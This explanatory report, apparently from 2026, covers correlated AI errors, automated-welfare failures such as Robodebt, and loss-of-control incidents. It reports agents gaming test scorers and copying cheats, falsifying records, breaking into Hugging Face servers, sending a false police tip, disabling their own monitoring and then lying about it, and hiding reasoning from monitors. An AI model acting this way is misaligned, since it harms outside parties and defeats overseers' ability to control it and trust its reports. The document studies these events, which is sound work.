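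Their argument works for jobs because the number of places is fixed. They acknowledge that it changes if every firm hires anyone who scores above a set threshold, since separate algorithms then give a candidate more chances to pass. Welfare benefits are closer to the threshold case. A government that wrongly refuses one person's benefit doesn't have to pay it to someone else, so a shared fault can raise the total number of people wrongly refused.

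### Shared information in a simulated market

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked at what correlated behaviour does when AI agents trade with one another. They separated each agent's trades into a part that responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and a remainder. If the remainders have variance *σ*² and average correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average across *N* agents is

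(1 − *ρ*)*σ*² / *N* + *ρσ*²

This is the earlier formula for the number of errors, rewritten for an average. Adding agents shrinks the first term but does not change the second, so a market with a million similar traders still has the risk that comes from their similarity.

To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. Adding more agents could not reduce the variance below 0.010, about half the variance of a single model. Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, whether or not the same company had made them. But the seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence for that trend is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide.

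They then simulated a market for 100 rounds, in which the asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later dropped to 90. Some traders used a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, depending on the run) and the rest traded at random. As the share of AI traders rose, prices followed the true value more closely. The AI traders' similarity helped because they had accurate information.

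The result reversed when every agent received the same eight pieces of false commentary, which claimed that the official estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders. Sonnet's trades moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, whereas all three models had traded in the right direction every time with neutral commentary.

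The false commentary included instructions to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether the agents would follow bad advice. A real market would also include people who had read something else. Still, the two results together are consistent with the arithmetic. Agents that act alike are useful when their shared information is right, but adding more of them makes things worse when it is wrong.

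### Cheating that spreads between agents

In these markets, the agents acted alike because they had similar models and read the same text. Agents that work in teams can also copy one another. If they copy a breach of their instructions, systematic error starts to overlap with loss of control.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in the marking. Each agent had to write code that would pass a set of tests, but one test had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions were to stop and explain if the task was impossible, and not to use tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns its expected answer.

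Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When Vaid put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. A follow-up experiment traced most of this increase to one sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the tests would be accepted. Once the record had entries, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work.

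Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. Adding a line that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat (20% of agents still cheated) than after (82%).

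Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one agent planted to cheat in every round. Agents could see the work of six neighbours, and nothing in the record was labelled "accepted". Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Where they posted warnings, it ended at 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

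Language models often imitate what is in front of them, including a working cheat. That may explain part of the result, though the label made a large difference even when the code was identical. Within one conversation, the habit carried over to new problems: 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. But the gap nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, and none of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated on the second problem.

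The choice of model also mattered. About 80% of the agents used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat, which shows that the copying isn't inevitable. Vaid notes that another team found the opposite ranking between earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models, so this is weak evidence about which company's models are safer.

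Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but in a case that Google DeepMind described, nobody planted one. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), 100 agents were working together on 71 open problems and had correctly solved 37 when one found a flaw in the automatic marking. The method of exploiting it spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the system had recorded the other 34 problems as solved.

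Each of these cheats would be a loss of control under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but not under Bengio and colleagues' narrower definition. The more useful finding for a regulator is that testing one agent at a time would have missed most of the problem. An agent that breaks the rule in 7% of solo tests may break it in nearly every case after one bad example.

### Robodebt

The experiments show how errors can become correlated, but the best evidence of harm comes from government programs that were much simpler. Robodebt ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. When its averaging formula produced a suspected overpayment, the department asked the person to explain the difference. If they didn't provide enough information, the department treated the suspected overpayment as a debt. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026),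 the government collected the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

This step made the formula's error far more damaging. A wrong estimate does little harm if an official has to confirm it before acting, but here the person accused had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions people who could not answer the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress.

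The court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The 433,000 figure is lower than the 526,000 people who received notices because some people's debts were based on payslips and bank statements instead of averaging. The judge also referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

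The legal magazine LSJ reports that in January and February 2015, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services warned the department designing it that the scheme would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging, and the Royal Commission found the proposal misleading. Once the scheme was running, people who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. The tribunal repeatedly held that averaging could not prove a debt. The government continued the scheme despite these rulings and legal advice to the same effect.

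Review failed largely because each appeal dealt with one person. People who won no longer owed the money, but the formula kept making the same error for everyone who hadn't appealed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that agencies identify tribunal rulings with wider significance and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish such rulings. It also proposed that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and consider giving a public body the power to audit them.

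APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, quotes Commissioner Catherine Holmes's finding that other watchdogs were ineffective "in presenting any hindrance to the Scheme's continuance". She named the tribunal, the Ombudsman, the Information Commissioner and the office that coordinates government legal services. She also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

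After a class action began in November 2019, the government promised to cancel the debts and refund the money. The refunds came fairly soon after the scheme ended, and the government had repaid A$707.9 million by the time the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement of a further A$112 million in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The judge thought incompetence was a more likely explanation than conspiracy and saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then uncovered more evidence, and the claimants appealed. In June 2026, almost seven years after the class action began, the court approved another A$475 million to complete the compensation. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, reports that about 125,000 people will share it, which averages about A$3,800 each before deductions. The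 New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, a harsh rule and a statistical model together harmed parents who received childcare benefit. The tax administration paid the benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents had been entitled to it. Parents had to pay part of the childcare fees themselves, and if they couldn't prove they had paid their whole share, the administration demanded the entire year's benefit back. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might therefore owe all €10,000, and many families faced demands for tens of thousands of euros.

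The model gave each application a risk score, and officials examined those with high scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million. The model had directed extra checks at people without Dutch citizenship, and under the repayment rule, small gaps in their paperwork left them with ruinous debts.

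Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents had been wronged, and the government has since recognised considerably more. It offered each of them at least €30,000, and the recovery operation is costing several billion euros. *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary inquiry's report published in December 2020, criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month.

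Australia's tribunal rejected the formula, but the government kept using it. In the Netherlands, the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost. The National Ombudsman called for compensation for 232 families in August 2017, but payments did not begin for more than two years. Some of the harm had little to do with any model. In several fraud investigations, officials stopped the benefits of every parent who used a suspected childcare agency, without reviewing individual cases.

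Michigan had a similar failure with MiDAS, a system that accused people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. The state later reviewed about 22,000 findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and reversed 93% of them.

### What can simple systems show about advanced AI?

We can't infer from these cases how often an advanced AI system would make mistakes. Robodebt's formula was arithmetic that anyone could check by hand, and the Dutch repayment rule would have been just as harsh if clerks had applied it on paper. The worst faults were legal and political. Australian officials had advice that averaging was unlawful, so an accuracy test would have confirmed a problem they had already been warned about.

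A law aimed only at AI might miss such systems. The EU AI Act sets duties on accuracy and human oversight, but it is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt would probably fall outside it, although the Dutch risk model might not.

The cases are better evidence about institutions. They show that an agency can repeat one error hundreds of thousands of times, that individual appeals may leave the cause untouched, and that the people affected are often those least able to object. Replacing the formula with a language model would change none of this. A capable model might make fewer errors, since it could read someone's payslips instead of averaging their income, but any remaining fault would be harder to find. A lawyer could see what was wrong with Robodebt by reading a description of it, whereas finding a similar fault in a trained model would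 require access to the data and a comparison of the model's decisions across many kinds of people.

The size of the risk also depends on how many agencies use the same model. Robodebt stayed within one country's benefits system. A general-purpose model could handle benefits in one place, loans in another and job applications in a third, and a flaw in how it processes irregular incomes could affect all of them. This is a reasonable inference from how the technology works and from the shared errors that Kim and colleagues measured, but nobody has yet documented a case on that scale. The harm so far comes from single-purpose systems.

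Sharing a system also has an advantage, because people can correct it everywhere at once. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every outcome depends on one algorithm than when it results from many interacting ones. Robodebt partly supports this. After the government stopped averaging in November 2019, the formula produced no new debts for anyone, whereas retraining thousands of clerks would have taken much longer. The fix is less complete if customers run their own copies of a model, since some will never install the update.

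An agency can correct a systematic error quickly if it is willing to. In 2025 Britain's tax authority, HMRC, began using flight records to look for families who had moved abroad while claiming child benefit. It stopped payments to the families it flagged without warning them. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reports that HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries within a few months, and that some of the families had only been on a short holiday. By January 2026, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*, HMRC had restored payments in more than 70% of the initial cases and changed its approach. HMRC had treated a rough indicator as proof, as the Australian government had with Robodebt. But HMRC began correcting its error within months, while the Australian government defended its formula for more than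 four years.

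## Have AI systems already acted outside their developers' control?

Officials could have switched off Robodebt at any time. Until the summer of 2026, researchers had mainly used laboratory experiments to study whether developers can always do the same with AI agents. That summer, several companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. These incidents were losses of control under the broad definition in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but not under the narrow definition that Bengio and colleagues use, because people regained control without extreme cost.

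### The three conditions

According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI system could escape control in that narrow sense only if three things were true at once:

- It is capable enough to undermine human control.
- It has a propensity to use its capabilities in that way.
- People deploy it where it has, or can gain, the access it would need.

In February 2026 they judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Agents consistently failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Models had disabled oversight and made false statements about it, but only in simulations, such as when researchers told them to reach a goal "at all costs". Models could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers, which they would need to run copies of themselves.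 Worrying behaviour usually failed in some basic way or was detected.

The judgement on propensity was less certain. Models sometimes did things nobody intended, such as threatening a user, but it was unclear whether this would lead to more harmful behaviour. Opportunity depends on what companies connect their systems to, and Bengio and colleagues warned that competition might push companies to spend less on limiting what AI can access.

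Huang and colleagues turned a similar idea into a number. They scored 13 models on misaligned motive (*M*), harm-enabling capability (*C*) and the ability to evade monitoring (*E*), and multiplied the results:

*M* × *C* × *E*

A model that scores near zero on any of the three therefore gets a low total. The totals correlated at 0.84 with how often each model did something harmful without being detected in 400 simulated cases. For individual scenarios the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation (0.57² ≈ 0.32). GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but GPT-5.2 failed less often, which suggests that capability alone is a poor guide to the risk. The test is somewhat circular, though, because Huang and colleagues built each scenario around the same traits the score measures.

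### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them access to its offices for six days.

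OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. Each agent receives a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. But many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's designers estimate that the required method cannot work on 30–40% of the programs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

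About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the traffic came from agents that were stuck, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had found the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting flags produced this way.

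Instead, the agents organised a large effort to fool a check that did not exist. One acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. Others that had nearly used up their computing budgets agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail, so that the rest could learn about the scorer. The search for information led them to Hugging Face, and on 11 July they gained control of some of its servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including over 90% of those already established on the message board.

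OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test data to a public page. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. This was probably the most important thing to rule out, because a corrupted model could have spread to many other companies.

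Nobody has fully explained how the attack ended. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down, but they do not know what it was. Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion with its own monitoring, locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. It disclosed the attack three days later without knowing whose agents were responsible.

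Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. An OpenAI security alert picked up unusual activity on 19 July, and the company began stopping the tests. The next day it linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

Safety filters on leading commercial models made the defence harder. They blocked Hugging Face's requests to analyse the attack records because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers.

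### What were the agents trying to do?

The main evidence of motive is the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% and finding solutions for about 30%. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for answers. Either way, the agents were trying to pass a test, and neither account describes an agent that set out to damage Hugging Face.

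Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. One agent that had helped start the attack vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it judged that this would cross an ethical line. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

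Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the records. All the examples the investigators found were small trials, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer. Reasoning about how to avoid detection by people was rare and weak. This is the investigation's most reassuring finding, but it depends heavily on how the investigators read the records.

### What remains disputed

The records were far too long for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. They did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

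An unreleased research model accounted for the other 95% or so. The investigators could not run it because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. OpenAI also removed some details of the model's training from the investigators' report. Their agreement with the company excluded anything after 13 July, the quality of the safeguards, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters.

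Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about the value of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One argued that it should not be called independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite the investigators again. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let them return for more data. The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions. Since much of the report is embarrassing for OpenAI, these criticisms mainly raise doubts about what it leaves out.

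Accounts also differ on when OpenAI knew. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) write in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* that the company did not detect the activity until mid-July. But OpenAI dates the first unauthorised message to 12 May and acknowledges that an internal team saw signs of the problem later that month. On 5 July, security staff responded to an outage that the agents had caused. They closed one security hole and happened to erase the messages while rebuilding the affected system. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board, and the tests resumed.

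### Other incidents, and where they fall on Apollo's scale

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Torreggiani and colleagues also report that OpenAI agents accessed a public United Nations data site more than 16,000 times between April and June, despite a filter meant to block them.

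The Medicare breach was one of many. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026). Some were therefore disclosed months after they happened.

Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic and Meta revealed in the summer that their agents had hacked companies after staff mistakenly gave them internet access during tests, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one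 case from July, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Their system marked it as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Each of these events is a deviation, the mildest degree on Apollo Research's scale, though the reasons differ.

| Event | Known harm | Delay | Why it is a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
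| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Exposure of private data and credentials | OpenAI identified its agents as the source nine days after the break-in | Limited damage, and people ended it within days |
| Medicare breach, June 2026 | Minor, according to the prime minister | About three months before the government knew | Small direct effects, with no sign of continuing harm |
| False police tip, July 2026 | None known, since the system treated it as spam | About two months | Trivial harm that needed no reversal |
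| Anthropic's other October cases | Minimal, according to Anthropic | Varied | Small effects, and Anthropic could cut off access |
| OpenAI's other published cases | Varied | Months in some cases | No known cost near the limit for a deviation |

The Hugging Face attack comes closest to the next degree, bounded loss of control. Neither company's account includes a cost, but repairing servers and replacing credentials would cost far less than the $1.4 billion threshold for that degree. The attack was harder to interrupt than one would expect from its cost, because agents regained access to outside systems within days of OpenAI's first repairs. If they had corrupted widely used models, the harm could have continued after every agent had stopped, and the attack might have qualified as bounded loss of control.

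Apollo's scale also does not account for how long an incident goes unnoticed. The false police tip did no known harm, yet Anthropic took two months to find and report it. A more damaging action could have stayed hidden just as long.

### Which February judgements still hold?

Much of what Bengio and colleagues wrote about capability is now out of date. They described sustained autonomous operation as not yet feasible. Five months later, some of OpenAI's agents ran for days, and one that was running out of budget passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget. The agents also overcame obstacles that skilled people had put in their way on the systems of two real companies.

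However, the agents misunderstood how the test worked, sometimes interfered with each other's work, and never found a general way past the scorer in the period that Wijk and colleagues studied. OpenAI thinks that pooling work and computing power let them achieve much more than any one agent could. A developer that tests agents only one at a time could therefore underestimate what a large group can do.

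The claim that people usually detect such behaviour now looks too optimistic. Hugging Face noticed the attack within about two days, but 68 days passed between the first unauthorised message at OpenAI and the alert that led the company to stop the tests.

Evidence of propensity now also comes from outside the laboratory, where hundreds of agents knowingly went beyond their task on real systems. This happened during a hacking test with reduced safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use. The agents also created much of their own opportunity, since OpenAI had not given them internet access or a way to communicate. The three conditions are therefore less separate than they look, because a capable enough system can widen its own access.

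The February judgement about self-copying has held up better. OpenAI's account does not describe any model copying itself to outside computers or resisting when staff stopped the tests. The overall conclusion, that current systems could not cause a permanent loss of control, also still holds, although the evidence for it is now weaker.

### Misalignment, persistence, poor containment or human error?

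All four explanations fit part of what happened in July. The agents' behaviour was misaligned in the sense that OpenAI did not intend it. Over-persistence is a milder form of misalignment, in which a model pursues a legitimate task past the point where it should stop. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up, and that those using the most reasoning effort did most of the damage. It also found that attempts to probe forbidden systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The training process had rewarded some of those attempts, so OpenAI may have accidentally trained its model to make them.

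Containment failed because agents could reach the internet through a system that OpenAI thought it had secured. Human error made this worse, as staff did not pass on the warning signs from May and the company did not run its usual monitors on these tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. California, which sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the attack was foreseeable.

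Experiments could help to separate these causes by changing one condition at a time:

- **The task.** Researchers could give the same model only solvable tasks, or full marks for reporting that a task is broken. If the break-ins stopped, over-persistence would be the likely cause. If they continued, the model would have learned something worse.
- **The oversight.** They could see whether the model behaves differently when it appears that nobody is watching. Hiding from people would be much stronger evidence of a dangerous goal than fooling a scorer.
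- **The environment.** They could move the model to a better-sealed system. If it kept trying to get out and failed, the original containment was at fault, but so was the model.

Human error needs another kind of evidence, namely records of who saw each warning and who had the authority to stop the tests.

OpenAI has made one such comparison. In a version of the test that it designed after the attack, a model tried to compromise its surroundings less than a hundredth as often when it had the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. This suggests that the setting matters a great deal, but it doesn't make the risk negligible. If, to use invented numbers, 600 of 30,000 agents would otherwise break out, a hundredfold reduction would still leave six. In July, one agent's message board was enough to draw in more than a thousand others.

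Outsiders could not repeat the comparison with the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had cut off access to it. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The researchers would ask what motives drove the behaviour and how training produced them.

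The evidence so far suggests that the agents were over-persistent, and that their actions reached another company because of poor containment and human error. The summer incidents at Anthropic and Meta involved the same combination. Staff connected agents to the internet by mistake, but ordinary software would not have started breaking into companies after the same mistake.

### Warning signs or contained failures?

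The case for treating these events as ordinary security failures is fairly good. The known harm was small. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure what its models could do, and it had better protections it could have switched on. Monitors could read the agents' reasoning, and the agents showed little sign of trying to deceive people. The remedies were also familiar, such as isolating test systems and watching them more closely. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. By late August it had also paused some training and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

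OpenAI nevertheless called the attack a "warning shot". Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and most of those that could join did, even though many recognised that it was outside their task. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar capabilities soon. A United Nations scientific panel, which Torreggiani and colleagues quote, called the attack one of "the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a possible loss of human control.

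Both readings can be true of July. People contained the damage, but the victim noticed the attack before the developer did, and most of the agents had already stopped for an unknown reason. The readings lead to different predictions. If the July incidents were ordinary security failures, incidents should become rarer and smaller as companies apply the protections they already have, but if they were warning signs, agents will increasingly interfere with those protections.

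Some early evidence supports the second prediction. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, ABC News, 2026). One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

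## Is catastrophic loss of control too speculative to regulate?

The AI agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 did limited damage, and people regained control of them. Many laws and bills address a much worse loss of control, one that kills a great many people or that nobody can reverse. Critics call this risk "speculative". They may mean that it has never happened, that nobody can estimate its probability, that the mechanism is implausible, or that attention to it distracts from the harm AI already does. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the rest.

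### It has never happened

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts the recent incidents at Level 2 on a warning scale from 0 to 4. The institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes Level 2 as isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same warning sign.

But a short record without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* a year, the chance of *n* years without one is

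(1 − *p*)^*n*

AI agents that can work alone for long periods have existed for three years at most, without a catastrophic loss of control. Statisticians usually reject an estimate of risk only if it would make the observed record less than 5% likely. By that standard, three years without a catastrophe rule out only an annual risk above 63%. Nobody suggests a risk that high, but the record can't distinguish a risk of 10% a year from one of 0.001%. A longer record would help less than it seems, because safe years with weak models are weak evidence about the safety of stronger ones.

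Near misses can be more informative. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied "precursors", events that left a reactor with at least a one-in-a-million chance of core damage. It can calculate that chance because engineers have a model of each plant that shows which further failures would have to happen before the core was damaged. Nobody has a comparable model of AI agents, so nobody can say how close the attack on Hugging Face came to a catastrophe.

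### Nobody can estimate its probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), probably the most influential sceptical work on the subject. They argue that a well-founded probability comes either from many similar past events, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker. Neither exists for AI catastrophe, so the published figures are personal judgements, and they often differ by orders of magnitude.

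Narayanan and Kapoor also define a speculative risk as one where we don't know whether the risk is zero, but further research could tell us. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement today would settle whether it will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same category as the asteroid and recommend policies that reduce the uncertainty.

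The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, objects to setting aside a whole category of risk in this way. The asteroid example partly supports both sides. Astronomers responded to a 2% risk by gathering more evidence, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor want for AI, but they didn't ignore it. They also knew they had seven years, whereas nobody knows how long researchers have to settle the question about AI.

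### What do expert surveys measure?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed recent figures. It reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks, held over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and change their answers. They divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual, and 9% if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk.

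These figures are easy to misread. "Catastrophic" included any financial loss above $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. An expert could reasonably have answered 17% while expecting one very expensive software failure and nothing close to a permanent loss of control. The experts also rated only the risks they specialised in, and people who choose to study a danger probably worry about it more than their colleagues do. When all the experts chose three top concerns from the full list, misalignment did not make the top five. They weren't told what the pragmatic efforts were, so the fall to 9% doesn't measure the effect of any particular law.

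Surveys from before 2025 are dated, but they show how much the answer depends on the question and on who is asked. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a much larger 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Only about 15% of those invited replied. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 compared AI experts with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects.

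| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | People at conferences on human-level AI | Existential catastrophe, if AI reaches human level | 24% (average) |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Members of a Greek AI association | The same | 6% (average) |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | The same | 0.38% (median) |
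| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 respondents | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment from AI | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Other respondents | The same, caused by people's inability to control AI | 10% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Specialists in the risk | Catastrophe from misalignment by 2030 | About 17% (average) |

The two results from 2023 can't both be right. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. The average answer to the broader question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. An audience at Harvard that answered a similar question before a public event on the subject averaged 50.5%, presumably because worried people are more likely to attend.

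Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. However, they also cite tournament estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030, which are far lower than theirs. The gap is partly because the tournaments counted only disasters that killed about 800 million people or more.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, points out that no expert has a track record of predicting AI that matches people at everything. But some narrower forecasts can already be checked. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of them said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less. AI proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. One result can't prove a probability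 wrong, and skill at mathematics isn't a danger in itself. Still, the proof is a reason to give less weight to reassuring forecasts that assume slow progress.

Taken together, the surveys show that many informed people take the risk seriously. They can't tell a regulator whether it is 0.1% or 10%.

### How much weight can insiders' fears bear?

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November 2026), Mills reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe it is safe to release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that had been difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the monitors. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others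 wanted the companies to stop training new models.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back even when doing so hurts its own interests.

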